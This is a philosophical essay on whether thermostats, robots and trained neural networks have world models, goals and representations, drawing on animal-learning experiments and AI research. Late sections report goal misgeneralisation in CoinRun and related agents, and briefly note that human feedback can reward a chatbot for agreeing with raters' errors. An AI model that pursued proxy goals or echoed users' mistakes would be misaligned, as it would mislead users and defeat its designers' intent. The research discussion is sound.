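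It doesn't follow that the table *uses* a world model. In the earlier example of a town with 100 junctions, one route-finder looks up each of 9,900 journeys in a table. If each entry gives the next junction on the journey, a clerk could go through them all and draw every road that lies on a chosen route. The table therefore contains enough information for most of a map. But the route-finder never assembles that information, because it reads only one entry at a time.

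The two devices differ in how they can be altered. If someone deletes a bridge from the map, the second route-finder changes all the journeys that used to cross it. The table has no bridge to delete, so someone would have to correct the entries for those journeys one at a time. If a system uses a world model, altering the part, or the pattern across parts, that encodes the model should change many responses in a coordinated way. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the policy, but not that the agent uses it for anything such as planning.

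The table may still contain representations. Each entry is there because it gives the right turn for a particular journey, so on Dretske's account an entry could represent which way to go. But the table lacks a structure that mirrors the town and helps find a route. Whether it therefore lacks a world model depends on how that term is defined. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says that the term remains loosely defined and that some uses of it cover even a policy, on the grounds that a policy implicitly contains a model. Zhu adds that learning a policy does not necessarily involve modelling the world explicitly.

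One might object that nobody could build such a table. With 20 states and 5 actions, if any state can follow any other, there are 2 × 10²¹ possible histories after ten actions, and each would need a row for every goal. The transition probabilities take at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers. A real agent that achieves deep goals must therefore compress the table enormously, and one way is to store the probabilities and plan with them. Similarly, under Wentworth's theorem, a regulator has to store a model only when its storage must be kept small.

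This is a good reason to expect capable agents to use models, but it doesn't prove that they do. An agent may compress a table in other ways, such as into rules of thumb that work well enough on the goals it actually meets. Researchers have to look inside a trained network and change what they find to learn which method it uses.

The same test shows clearly that the heater uses its model, even though the model is a single number, *z*. If an engineer resets *z* from 2 to 1 on a freezing day, the heating immediately drops by 1 degree per hour, and the room cools until the error builds *z* back up. The giant table could perform far more impressive tasks and still contain a model only in the sense that someone else could extract one.

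## Does a set point represent a goal?

The heater with a stored value *z* brings its room to 20° because its rule contains a set point of 20. People naturally call 20° the heater's goal. *z* arguably describes how much heat the room needs, but the set point stays at 20 however cold the room gets, so it doesn't describe the room. If the set point represents anything, it is a directive representation, which specifies what to bring about.

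### Three ways to warm a room

Suppose a room is at 60°F each morning and has to reach 68. A heater on a timer adds 2 degrees an hour for four hours and then stops. This brings the room to 68, but if the room starts at 56 it only reaches 64, because the result doesn't affect what the heater does. Another heater has an element that conducts less electricity as it warms, so its output falls as the room heats up. In steady weather it brings the room to the same temperature from 60 or from 56. Feedback controls this heater, though no part of it corresponds to 68. A person who wants the room at 68 might watch a thermometer and feed a stove, guided by an inner state that stands for the result.

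Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to restore purpose as a scientific concept by defining it through behaviour. They call an object's activity purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else in space or time. A clock runs in an orderly way, and its maker had a purpose, but it is not purposeful in this sense because it has no final condition to reach. A gun isn't either, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful regardless of how anyone uses it.

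They also separate purposeful behaviour with feedback from purposeful behaviour without it. The torpedo uses feedback to keep correcting its steering according to how far it is off course. A frog strikes at a fly without feedback, because the strike is over before a signal from the eye could alter it. They are not quite consistent here, because they also say that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. They seem to mean that the frog needs a signal from the fly at some time, though not during the strike.

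This classification puts a thermostat in the category of purposeful behavior with feedback. The self-limiting heater and the person with the stove belong there too, because Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignore what is inside the object. Their classification therefore can't show whether anything in a thermostat stands for 68 degrees.

Their discussion of voluntary action comes closer. When a person lifts a glass of water, they write, she selects a purpose, not particular muscle contractions. An experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of her brain produces movements but not a purpose. They also describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. As such a patient brings a glass towards the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The patient presumably still wants to drink, so a goal can persist when the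 feedback that should achieve it fails.

In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, the zoologist David McFarland questions whether the study of animal behaviour needs the concepts of goal-directed and intentional behaviour. At the other extreme, the philosopher Alan Montefiore argues that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without them. In *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995), McFarland and Peter Lanz argue that different kinds of purposive behaviour involve different notions of a goal. They also hold that information exists whether or not anything uses it, while a representation requires a user. So if a thermostat represents its goal, some part of it should use the representation.

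### Where a thermostat's goal might be

In a thermostat, the position of the dial is the obvious candidate for a representation of a goal. Turning the dial from 68 to 72 moves the electrical contact, so the strip must bend by a different amount to break the circuit, and the room gets warmer. The dial keeps its position while the room's temperature changes, as one would expect of a goal. The room can also fail to reach the temperature set on the dial. If the furnace breaks down, the dial still points to 68 while the room falls to 50.

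But the dial affects the furnace only through a comparison. An electronic thermostat subtracts the room's temperature from the set point and uses only the difference. A set point of 68 in a room at 67 gives a difference of 1 degree, and so does a set point of 72 in a room at 71. The furnace receives the same signal in both cases, so the signal doesn't show which temperature is the goal. If anything uses the set point, it is the circuit that makes the comparison. A bimetal thermostat lacks even this circuit, and a gap between two pieces of metal serves the same function.

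One can also say that the goal is nowhere in the device since, as Bennett observed, we can describe how it works without mentioning one. Some arithmetic supports this answer. Take the heater without a stored value, which sets its heating *u* from the room's temperature *T*. Its rule has several equivalent forms:

u = 0.4(20 − T) = 8 − 0.4T = 0.4(16 − T) + 1.6.

Engineers could build a different heater from each expression. The first compares the room's temperature with a set point of 20°. The second starts from a heating rate of 8 and subtracts 0.4 for every degree on its sensor, so it has no set point. The third compares the room's temperature with a set point of 16° and always adds 1.6. All three give the same output at every temperature, so the room settles at 16° with any of them when it is 0° outside. If a set point represents a goal, the first heater misses its goal by 4 degrees, the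 second has no goal, and the third meets its goal exactly.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a regulator's set point is, or even whether it has one. Watt's governor has no separate part for the desired speed, which depends on the arms, the linkage and the engine together. A thermostat does have a separate part, a dial that someone can adjust. That makes the dial a candidate for a representation, but a light switch is adjustable too, and few people would say it represents a bright room.

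### Representations and triggers

On Ward's view, ascribing content to a state marks it as helping to keep something constant. For a directive state, the constant is an outcome, while the behaviour needed to achieve it varies. She therefore counts a directive state as a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. A state that reliably brings about one particular behaviour is only a trigger, which she regards as the directive counterpart of a receptor.

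Her main example is a state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, that makes a monkey grasp things. The monkey may use different fingers or start with its hand in a different position, and later stages of the motor system adjust for a slippery or awkwardly shaped object. The same state leads to a successful grasp each time, so it represents grasping. An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner works similarly on a larger scale, since a person can carry it out by going to a shop, asking a neighbour or looking in the garden.

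When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, by contrast, it releases a chemical where it meets a muscle, which makes the muscle more likely to contract. The neuron has no other way to make the muscle contract, so its firing is a trigger, and we don't need to call it a command. Rosenblueth and colleagues made a similar distinction between selecting a purpose and stimulating the pathways that carry it out.

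Ward applies the criterion to the governor in a footnote. She concludes that the angle of the arms is not a directive representation of the steam valve's opening, because it can move the valve only through one series of linked parts.

"Specific" in the criterion means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. States of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced help her throw a ball, but they help with almost every other action too, so they don't represent throwing. Because the criterion uses the word "can", a brain state that has always caused the same kind of grasp still represents grasping if it would have produced a different movement had the person lost a finger or met an obstacle.

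### One movement with several functions

Carolyn Price proposed a different test in a 2001 book. She agrees that content should help explain behaviour, and adds that the explanation should show why the behaviour was appropriate. Raising an arm can have different functions, such as greeting a friend or keeping the sun out of one's eyes, so we need to know the person's goal to see why it was appropriate. The movement of the blood always has the same function, so we can explain it without saying that the heart represents a goal.

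On one reading, Price holds that a system's states have directive content when the system selects movements that serve different functions at different times. Ward objects that this condition leaves out what happens inside the system. A bacterium's flagellum, its whip-like tail, may move it towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another. The condition would then imply that representations control the tail, however simple the mechanism that drives it.

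On another reading, Price also requires that when the same movement serves a different function, a different inner state produces it. Honey bees fit this requirement, since the same wingbeats may take a bee to one patch of flowers on a still day and to another in a crosswind, and a different dance prompts each flight. Ward agrees that the dance is a directive representation, but on the grounds that a single dance can produce whatever flying the wind requires. She sees no reason why a state's status as a directive representation should depend on whether other states could cause the same movement.

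Price and Ward disagree about an animal with a navigation system that always takes it back to its birthplace to mate. Price says there is no goal for it to represent, because its movements always have the same function. Ward replies that a state that makes the animal swim in water and fly in air would help to explain how it keeps getting home. I find Ward's reply more convincing, but it doesn't entirely answer Price's worry.

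The demand for a specific contribution brings back one part of it. The state meets her criterion if altering it would send the animal to a different river. If no change to the state could send the animal anywhere else, it is hard to say what makes the state about this place.

### How many behaviours does a heart have?

Behaviours are as hard to count as stimuli, and if we divide them finely enough, every trigger counts as a representation. A motor neuron meets its muscle at several places, so one could say it has several ways to make the muscle contract. One could also say that a heart beating 80 times a minute is doing something different from a heart beating 90 times.

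Ward offers two possible replies without fully endorsing either. One is that the purpose of an explanation determines which differences count. Researchers rarely care at which junction a motor neuron released its chemical, so they have no reason to count releases at different junctions as separate behaviours. But then a state may be a representation in one research project and not in another. The other reply is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. She admits that this may only move the problem, or may be circular if we need the same facts about that part both to count the behaviours and to show that the state is a representation.

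Work on signalling games suggests an almost opposite criterion, on which a signal is more like a command the more tightly it is tied to one act. Ward answers that this work assumes the signal is a representation and asks only what kind of content it has. If tight coupling were the test of whether something represents at all, the heart would count as representing. She adds that a command could be tightly coupled to a distant outcome while leaving the movements open, which would reconcile the two criteria. That works for an order such as "get to safety", but not for a signal that can only produce one fixed swerve. Such a signal is a clear command under signalling theory but a trigger under her criterion.

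She accepts that, under her criterion, many states would lack the content that neuroscientists ascribe to them. She sees this as an advantage because scientists use the word "represent" so loosely.

### A thermostat with more than one option

Ward doesn't discuss thermostats, but we can apply her criterion to one that can only switch a heater on and off. Its closed contact is a trigger, because it can warm the room in only one way. The dial is less clear. A setting of 68 turns the heater on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, and both help to keep the room at 68. If what counts as a behaviour depends on the system that uses the state, the dial might meet the criterion, because the furnace responds differently in the two cases. But when the heater is off, the room cools only if the weather is cool enough. On a hot day it may reach 85, and the thermostat can't do anything else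 to lower the temperature. It seems more reasonable to say that the thermostat has one behaviour, which it either performs or doesn't, and that the dial only adjusts when it does so.

Suppose a thermostat can heat, cool or open a vent. It does nothing while the room is within 2 degrees of the dial setting. If the room is too cold, it opens the vent when the air outside is warmer than the setting, and otherwise heats. If the room is too warm, it opens the vent when the air outside is cooler than the setting, and otherwise cools.

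| Room | Outside | Response with the dial at 68 | Response with the dial at 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62° | 40° | Heat | Heat |
| 62° | 80° | Open the vent | Open the vent |
| 71° | 60° | Open the vent | Heat |
| 71° | 85° | Cool | Open the vent |

While the dial stays at 68, the same setting leads to three different behaviours, each of which brings the room closer to 68 degrees. A small turn of the dial also produces a small change in the temperature the room settles at. The dial setting therefore meets both parts of the criterion and represents a room at 68 degrees, even though the device follows a fixed rule and learns nothing.

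Suppose instead that someone installs separate controls for the heater, the cooler and the vent, and adjusts them so that together they respond exactly as this thermostat does with its dial at 68. The room would be the same temperature as with the thermostat, whatever the weather. But each control would affect only one appliance, so none would represent the goal. To keep the room at 74, someone would have to adjust each control separately, and if they forgot one, the heater and the cooler might work against each other. Distinguishing the two systems is an advantage of the criterion over the first reading of Price, because they differ in how they work inside.

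The criterion identifies a real difference, which helps predict what happens when someone changes the setting. Some people will still think that a cooler and a vent are not enough to turn a trigger into a representation of a goal.

### Rats that stop pressing, and rats that don't

Psychologists who study animal learning use a different test to find out whether an animal performs an action because of its outcome. They make the outcome less valuable to the animal without letting it perform the action, then see whether it performs the action less as soon as it has the chance.

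In the classic experiment, published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and also gave them another kind for free. Then, with no lever available, they taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and others to dislike the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. Finally they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now delivered nothing. The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

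Illness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill. No rat had pressed the lever and then received food it disliked, either. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Lecture slides titled *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson's 1985 conclusion that knowledge of the relation between action and goal seemed to control the pressing. They also quote his later comment that some pressing continued after the food's value changed, which he and his colleagues suspected was habit.

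Adams reported in 1982 that more training could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it drops when the pellets lose their value, and a habit if it doesn't.

The experimenters have to withhold the food during the test, as *Stimulus control of habits* shows. Rats that had learned to dislike sucrose pellets pressed the levers as much as other rats when pressing delivered nothing, but less than the others once it produced pellets again. If the researchers had run only the second test, the pressing would have looked goal-directed, even though the unpleasant pellets could simply have been weakening a habit.

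A reward can lose value without making an animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or a different one. Mice with limited training then pressed less if they had drunk the earned flavour than if they had drunk the other. They drank similar amounts of both, so being full could not explain the difference.

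The effect of long training is less dependable. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* says it has been replicated repeatedly in animals and people, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce it in people. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after having free access to it. A single animal can also give different results for different actions, so the test classifies actions rather than whole animals. After long training, the mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but their licking and checks for food remained sensitive to its value.

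### Devaluing a machine's outcome

Researchers have run the test on simulated agents. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent receives a reward of 1 if it presses a lever and then goes to the food tray. After training, the researchers pair the food with poison, which changes the food's reward to −1.

Two simpler programs show what the test can detect. One stores a single number, the value of pressing, which is 1 after training. The other stores the fact that pressing produces food and, separately, the value of food. When the food's value changes to −1, the second program works out that pressing is now worth −1 and stops at once. The first still has a value of 1 for pressing, so it carries on. Suppose that after each press it moves this value a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received. If pressing delivers the poisoned food,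 then after *n* presses the value is

−1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ,

which falls below zero after the seventh press. If pressing delivers nothing, the value is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks but never falls below zero. With its learning switched off, the program would keep pressing in either case.

An immediate drop is therefore evidence that the machine keeps the value of an outcome separate from the action that produces it. But a direct connection can give the same result. An engineer could fit a robot with a sensor that detects when it has had enough of a food and cuts the power to the arm that presses the lever. A lookup table could have one row for "lever, hungry" and another for "lever, full". The drop is stronger evidence when the outcome loses its value in a way that neither the designer nor the training prepared the machine for.

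A thermostat gets an easy pass of this sort when its dial is turned down. With the dial at 68 and the room at 64, the heater is on, and moving the dial to 60 turns it off immediately. The thermostat doesn't have to connect heating with warmth, because the dial acts directly on the switch. A similar change in Adams and Dickinson's experiment would have been to directly remove the rat's urge to press.

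A machine can also fail the test for reasons that have little to do with goals. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that some apparent habits in people are artefacts of experiments that did not devalue the reward properly. The same could happen with a neural network whose weights are frozen, because information that an outcome has become bad can reach it only through its inputs or stored activity. If the network continues as before, the experimenter needs to check that it received this information before concluding that it has no goal.

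Even a genuine failure of the test may concern only one of several possible goals. Suppose an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it now dislikes, and pushes the lever down with its nose when something blocks its paw. According to the test, the pressing no longer depends on the value of the food. But by Ward's criterion, the state that produces the pressing could still represent an outcome, namely that the lever goes down.

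## Does a goal fixed by the designer belong to the system?

Saying that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 68 degrees may mean that its designer wanted that result, that someone built the device to produce it, or that something inside the device stands for it. These are separate facts. An inventor may want a warm room and build a heater that doesn't work. The self-limiting heater can hold the right temperature with no part that stands for that temperature. A dial accidentally turned to 86 may stand for a temperature that nobody wants.

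### A goal that disappears when the machine is built

In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed a method for building agents from symbolic specifications. As Kaelbling explains in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, the designer specifies what an agent should know and how it should behave, and a compiler turns the specifications into a digital circuit called a situated automaton. According to the survey entry *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the circuit contains no symbolic expressions and manipulates no symbols, and it can respond within a provable time limit.

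The theory also defines what such a circuit knows. A part *x* of the machine, such as a wire, carries the information that *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation where *x* has its present value. This condition is much stricter than covariation. If a thermostat's contact is right 90% of the time, its signal makes it more probable that the room is cold, but it doesn't carry the information that the room is cold in this sense.

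Information of this kind can't be false. If a wire is on while *p* is false, the wire never carried the information that *p*, and the designer must have overlooked a possible situation. A later report from Teleos Research extended the theory to situations that involve probabilities.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep at least 40 centimetres from every wall. The robot drives forward at 30 centimetres per second and checks its two sonar sensors ten times a second. Each sensor turns on a wire when there is a wall within 50 centimetres on its side of the robot's path. The robot turns on the spot, so turning never brings it closer to a wall. From these facts, a compiler could produce two rules that override the motors' normal forward motion:

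- If the left wire is on, turn right.
- If only the right wire is on, turn left.

The robot travels 3 centimetres between checks, so if it starts in the open, it will turn before it gets closer than 47 centimetres to a wall. When the left wire is on, it carries the information that there is a wall within 50 centimetres on the left. But no part of the circuit carries the designer's figure of 40 centimetres. The compiler could have produced the same two rules if the designer had asked for 30 centimetres, or 45, so an engineer could not work out the designer's figure from the robot alone. The robot might also get stuck in a corner, swinging left and right for ever, which would satisfy the specification even if the designer had hoped for a clean floor.

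In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon defend symbolic AI against a movement that emphasised an agent's interaction with its immediate surroundings. They argue that the systems usually offered as examples of that approach are "thoroughly symbolic (and representational)". The wall-avoiding robot could also be called symbolic, since each wire indicates a wall and controls a response, but even if the left wire is a symbol for a wall, it isn't a symbol for keeping 40 centimetres away. Each wire only triggers a turn, so it doesn't meet Ward's criterion that a directive representation must be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours.

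### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans the scene, and fires at any area whose blue value passes a threshold. An observer would probably conclude that its goal is to eliminate blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, however many times it enters the room. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it fires at yellow objects instead.

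The table compares this program with two goals that an observer might attribute to the robot. The last case comes from a reader's comment on the post.

| Situation | If the goal were less blue in the world | If the goal were less blue in the camera image | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue object is in view | Shoot it | Shoot it | Shoots it |
| A grey projector makes a blue hologram | Destroy the projector | Destroy the projector or look away | Shoots at the hologram |
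| A lens makes yellow things look blue | Remove the lens, or shoot what looks yellow | Shoot yellow things, or look away | Shoots yellow things |
| A mirror lets the robot shoot its own camera | Leave the camera alone | Shoot the camera | Leaves the camera alone, unless it looks blue |

The robot's behavior in the first situation is consistent with each of the goals, and an observer might never see it in any other situation. Alexander concludes that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning it carries out its program and doesn't choose actions by how well they promote some result. If the Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the goal belonged to the department and was lost when programmers turned it into code.

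Wei Dai, another reader, imagined a robot that behaves the same way but chooses its actions for their results. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell will change colour when shot, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot also shoots at the hologram, because its model wrongly predicts that this will remove some blue. So futile behaviour in new conditions doesn't show that a system has no goal, since it may have a goal and a bad model.

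An experimenter can distinguish the two robots only by changing something inside them. If the grid robot gets a model that includes holograms and projectors, it should shoot the projector. Alexander's robot would keep shooting at the hologram even if it had an intelligent module that understood projectors, because the module would not be connected to the laser.

Alexander also points out that his robot does nothing to stop people from fitting the lens. This is weaker evidence that the robot lacks a goal. A thermostat that can heat, cool or open a vent also does nothing to stop someone from holding a candle under its sensor, yet its dial meets Ward's criterion.

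### Derived and original content

If the goal belonged to the department, perhaps any meaning the robot's states have belongs to the department too. Sprevak and Fallon define derived content as content that depends on outside interpreters and social conventions. The word "blue" has derived content, because it is connected to a colour only by how English speakers use it. Content that doesn't depend on such interpreters and conventions is original, or intrinsic. Many philosophers think that human thoughts have original content and that words get their content from thoughts.

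There is a good argument that a designer's purposes can supply only derived content. Alexander mentions that his robot might instead be a surgical device for destroying cancer cells marked with blue dye. Suppose a hospital and a security agency buy identical robots. The state that fires the laser could mean "cancer cell" in one and "terrorist" in the other. If the buyers swap robots, the contents swap too, though nothing inside either machine has changed, so the difference in content comes from the buyers' plans.

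Content that depends on something outside the system isn't necessarily derived. On teleosemantic theories, a frog's states owe their content to natural selection, which is also outside the frog but doesn't interpret anything. Dennett used this comparison in a 1987 essay to attack the distinction between original and derived content. He imagined a vending machine that accepts US quarters and then gets a new owner in Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means the Panamanian coin. Dennett argued that natural selection gives human states their functions in much this way, so human content is no more original than the machine's.

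One can reject Dennett's conclusion and still accept that a system's history can give it original content. One would then have to decide whether training counts as that kind of history.

### What training adds

Training a network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this resembles natural selection, because the effects help to explain why the weights are there. An engineer who designs a circuit by hand decides what each part should do, but one who trains a network usually doesn't know what a given unit will do, so that unit's function can hardly come from a plan for it.

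Something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. If a gas hose leaks and the fumes poison whoever comes to mend it, the leak lasts because it poisons people, but that isn't its function. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who holds that only certain processes can create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

Having a function is also different from having a goal. A heart's function is to pump blood, but it isn't an agent. Butlin says the same of AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet received the correct label after each training image, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. So it could learn to give correct answers, but not to give an answer because of what it would make possible later.

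Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback on an action is a numerical reward and the situation that follows. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

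where R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation.

Suppose the system can either take 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which scores nothing. Behind the door is a lever that ends the game with 10 points. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the value of the expression. The first pull of the lever raises its estimate to 5. The next time the system opens the door, the expression equals 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening it rises to 2.25. That is higher than the estimate for taking the point, which can't exceed 1, so the system now prefers to open the door for the points it leads to.

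On Butlin's account, a system has goals if and only if this kind of learning, which is sensitive to the results of actions, has shaped its outputs. The system keeps its goals after engineers freeze its weights, because the same history still explains what it does. A network that learned to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples would have no goals, even if it played identically. The wall-avoiding robot and a robot programmed with a route through a maze would have no goals either.

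Butlin builds on Dretske's theory of agency. Dennett objected to that theory by asking why learning should create agency when evolution and design don't. Butlin replies that without a learning requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents, and that agents should have some independence from what their designers knew. He admits that this is not a full defence of the requirement.

If the copied network's training happened to end with exactly the same weights as DQN's, no test of the two networks could show which one had goals. Butlin accepts that a system's history determines whether it has goals. But then a goal in his sense explains how a system came to behave as it does, and doesn't help someone who already knows the weights predict its behavior.

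A system also doesn't need to represent a goal to have one in Butlin's sense. R-Max, an algorithm he discusses, stores tables of the expected results and rewards of actions and uses them to look several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control only averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing the situations the action led to. Butlin counts both as agents with goals. He says his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour in animals differs from habit. Training might therefore make a goal the system's own without making the system represent it.

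### Are a chatbot's states about the world?

Language models raise a similar question about descriptive content. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the states of a network trained only on text can be about things outside language. They start from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up string after string of shapes without learning what any of them means.

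The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that a state refers to something in the world if it has a suitable causal and informational connection to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. These two conditions are close to Dretske's conditions for representation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the first condition through human testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A model trained on what people have written is connected to uranium in the same way. Its states got their content through people, but that doesn't mean they have content only when someone interprets them.

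The function of predicting the next word doesn't meet the second condition, because success at it depends only on the text. But developers usually train chatbots further with human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that after this training, success depends partly on how the world is, so a false answer is a failure by the system's own standard.

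On this view, giving a model more kinds of input doesn't by itself make its states refer to the world. CLIP, a neural network, learned to match images with captions. Success in its training meant only pairing them correctly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that its states don't refer to the world.

One weakness of the argument from human feedback is that the people who rank answers reward what they *believe* is true. Suppose they are wrong about 10 questions out of 100. A model that always agrees with them would score 100, while one that always tells the truth would score 90. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that on the other 90 questions the training still favours states that carry information about the world. But it also favours states that carry information about human opinion, and it isn't clear which kind of information the states have the function of carrying. The same difficulty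 arises for the frog, whose signal might mean "food" or "small dark thing".

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it was. If they are right, a model's states can be true or false whether or not it understands anything, a more modest but still important conclusion.

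Two readers raised a harder objection to a blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their argument from *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Wolfgang Stegemann commented that humans supply the meaning at every stage, because they write the text, choose the targets and interpret the results. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common industrial regulator that an engineer tunes until it works well.

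The heater with a stored value *z*, which adds up past errors, is a simple regulator of this type. Suppose an engineer tries several rates at which *z* can change and keeps the one that brings the room back to 20° fastest. *z* then carries information about how much heat the room needs, and the engineer kept that version because this information is useful. It seems to meet both conditions. If *z* has only derived content because the engineer judged what counted as success, then the chatbot's content is derived too, because people ranked its answers. If the chatbot's content is original, it is hard to deny that *z* has some original content too. The engineer understands what *z* does, while nobody may understand a given state of the chatbot, but that is a difference in what people know about the two systems.

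### When the coin moves

Even if training gives a system a goal of its own, the goal may not be the one its designers wanted. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still handled the obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

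The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Although this training signal matched their goal, the agent pursued a different outcome. In other systems the training signal itself is faulty, as when people reward a chatbot for agreeing with their mistakes.

Fodor's argument about the frog relied on the unrealistic assumption that flies and small dark moving things always coincide. A similar assumption was true in the CoinRun training levels, where the coin was always at the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" therefore fit the agent's successes equally well, but only touching the coin produced the reward. Butlin's account, which ties goals to reward, suggests that the agent's goal was the coin and that it failed by its own standard when it ran past the coin. Its behaviour suggests that its goal was the end of the level, in which case it succeeded.

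In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found the same pattern in other systems whose designers had specified the reward correctly. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept incurring penalties.

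Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the coin is away from the end in only 1 of every 1,000 training levels. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin in that one level, still gets 99.9% of the available reward, so training on average reward does little to change this habit. The remedy is to train the agent to minimise its largest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the best possible reward. The researchers proved that goal misgeneralisation can occur with training on average reward, but not if training fully minimises the largest regret. In their experiments, practical versions of regret-based training were more robust but didn't always achieve this minimum. The remedy also requires some levels in which running to the end doesn't get the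 coin.

Running past the coin doesn't show that an agent represents the end of the level, either. The agent may only have learned to run right and jump over obstacles. An experimenter could test this with a level that ends on the left. If the agent ran left, it would not just be following that rule, but a cue such as the look of the final wall might still be guiding it directly. To find out whether a state inside the network represents the agent's destination, researchers would have to change that state and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as they have done with a network that solves mazes.

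## Do trained networks that only map inputs to outputs represent anything?

The maze-solving network is as fixed as a reflex, since its weights are frozen and it keeps no memory of earlier inputs. It receives a small picture of a maze and returns a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. A thermostat has a single bent strip between input and output, whereas the maze network has 15 convolutional layers, each of which detects small patterns all over a grid. About halfway through, these layers produce 32,768 numbers, called activations, which vary with the picture. If the network represents anything, it probably does so through activations or patterns of them.

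### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers look for representations in a network by reading its activations and by changing them. A staircase light with a switch at each end shows how both methods work. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, a network with two inner units can control the light:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

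h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

light = h₁ − 2h₂.

With one switch up, the inner units are 1 and 0, and the output is 1, which means "on". With both up, the inner units are 2 and 1, and the output is 0.

A probe is a small program that an experimenter trains to work out a feature from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. No linear probe of the two switches can tell whether exactly one is up, because each switch alone would have to raise the total above the threshold, and both together would raise it further. A linear probe of h₁ and h₂ can detect this feature by computing h₁ − 2h₂.

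The inner units put information from the switches into a form that a simple next step can use, without adding any information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe vision similarly. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object is in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Later stages of the visual system put that information into a form that a linear decoder can extract.

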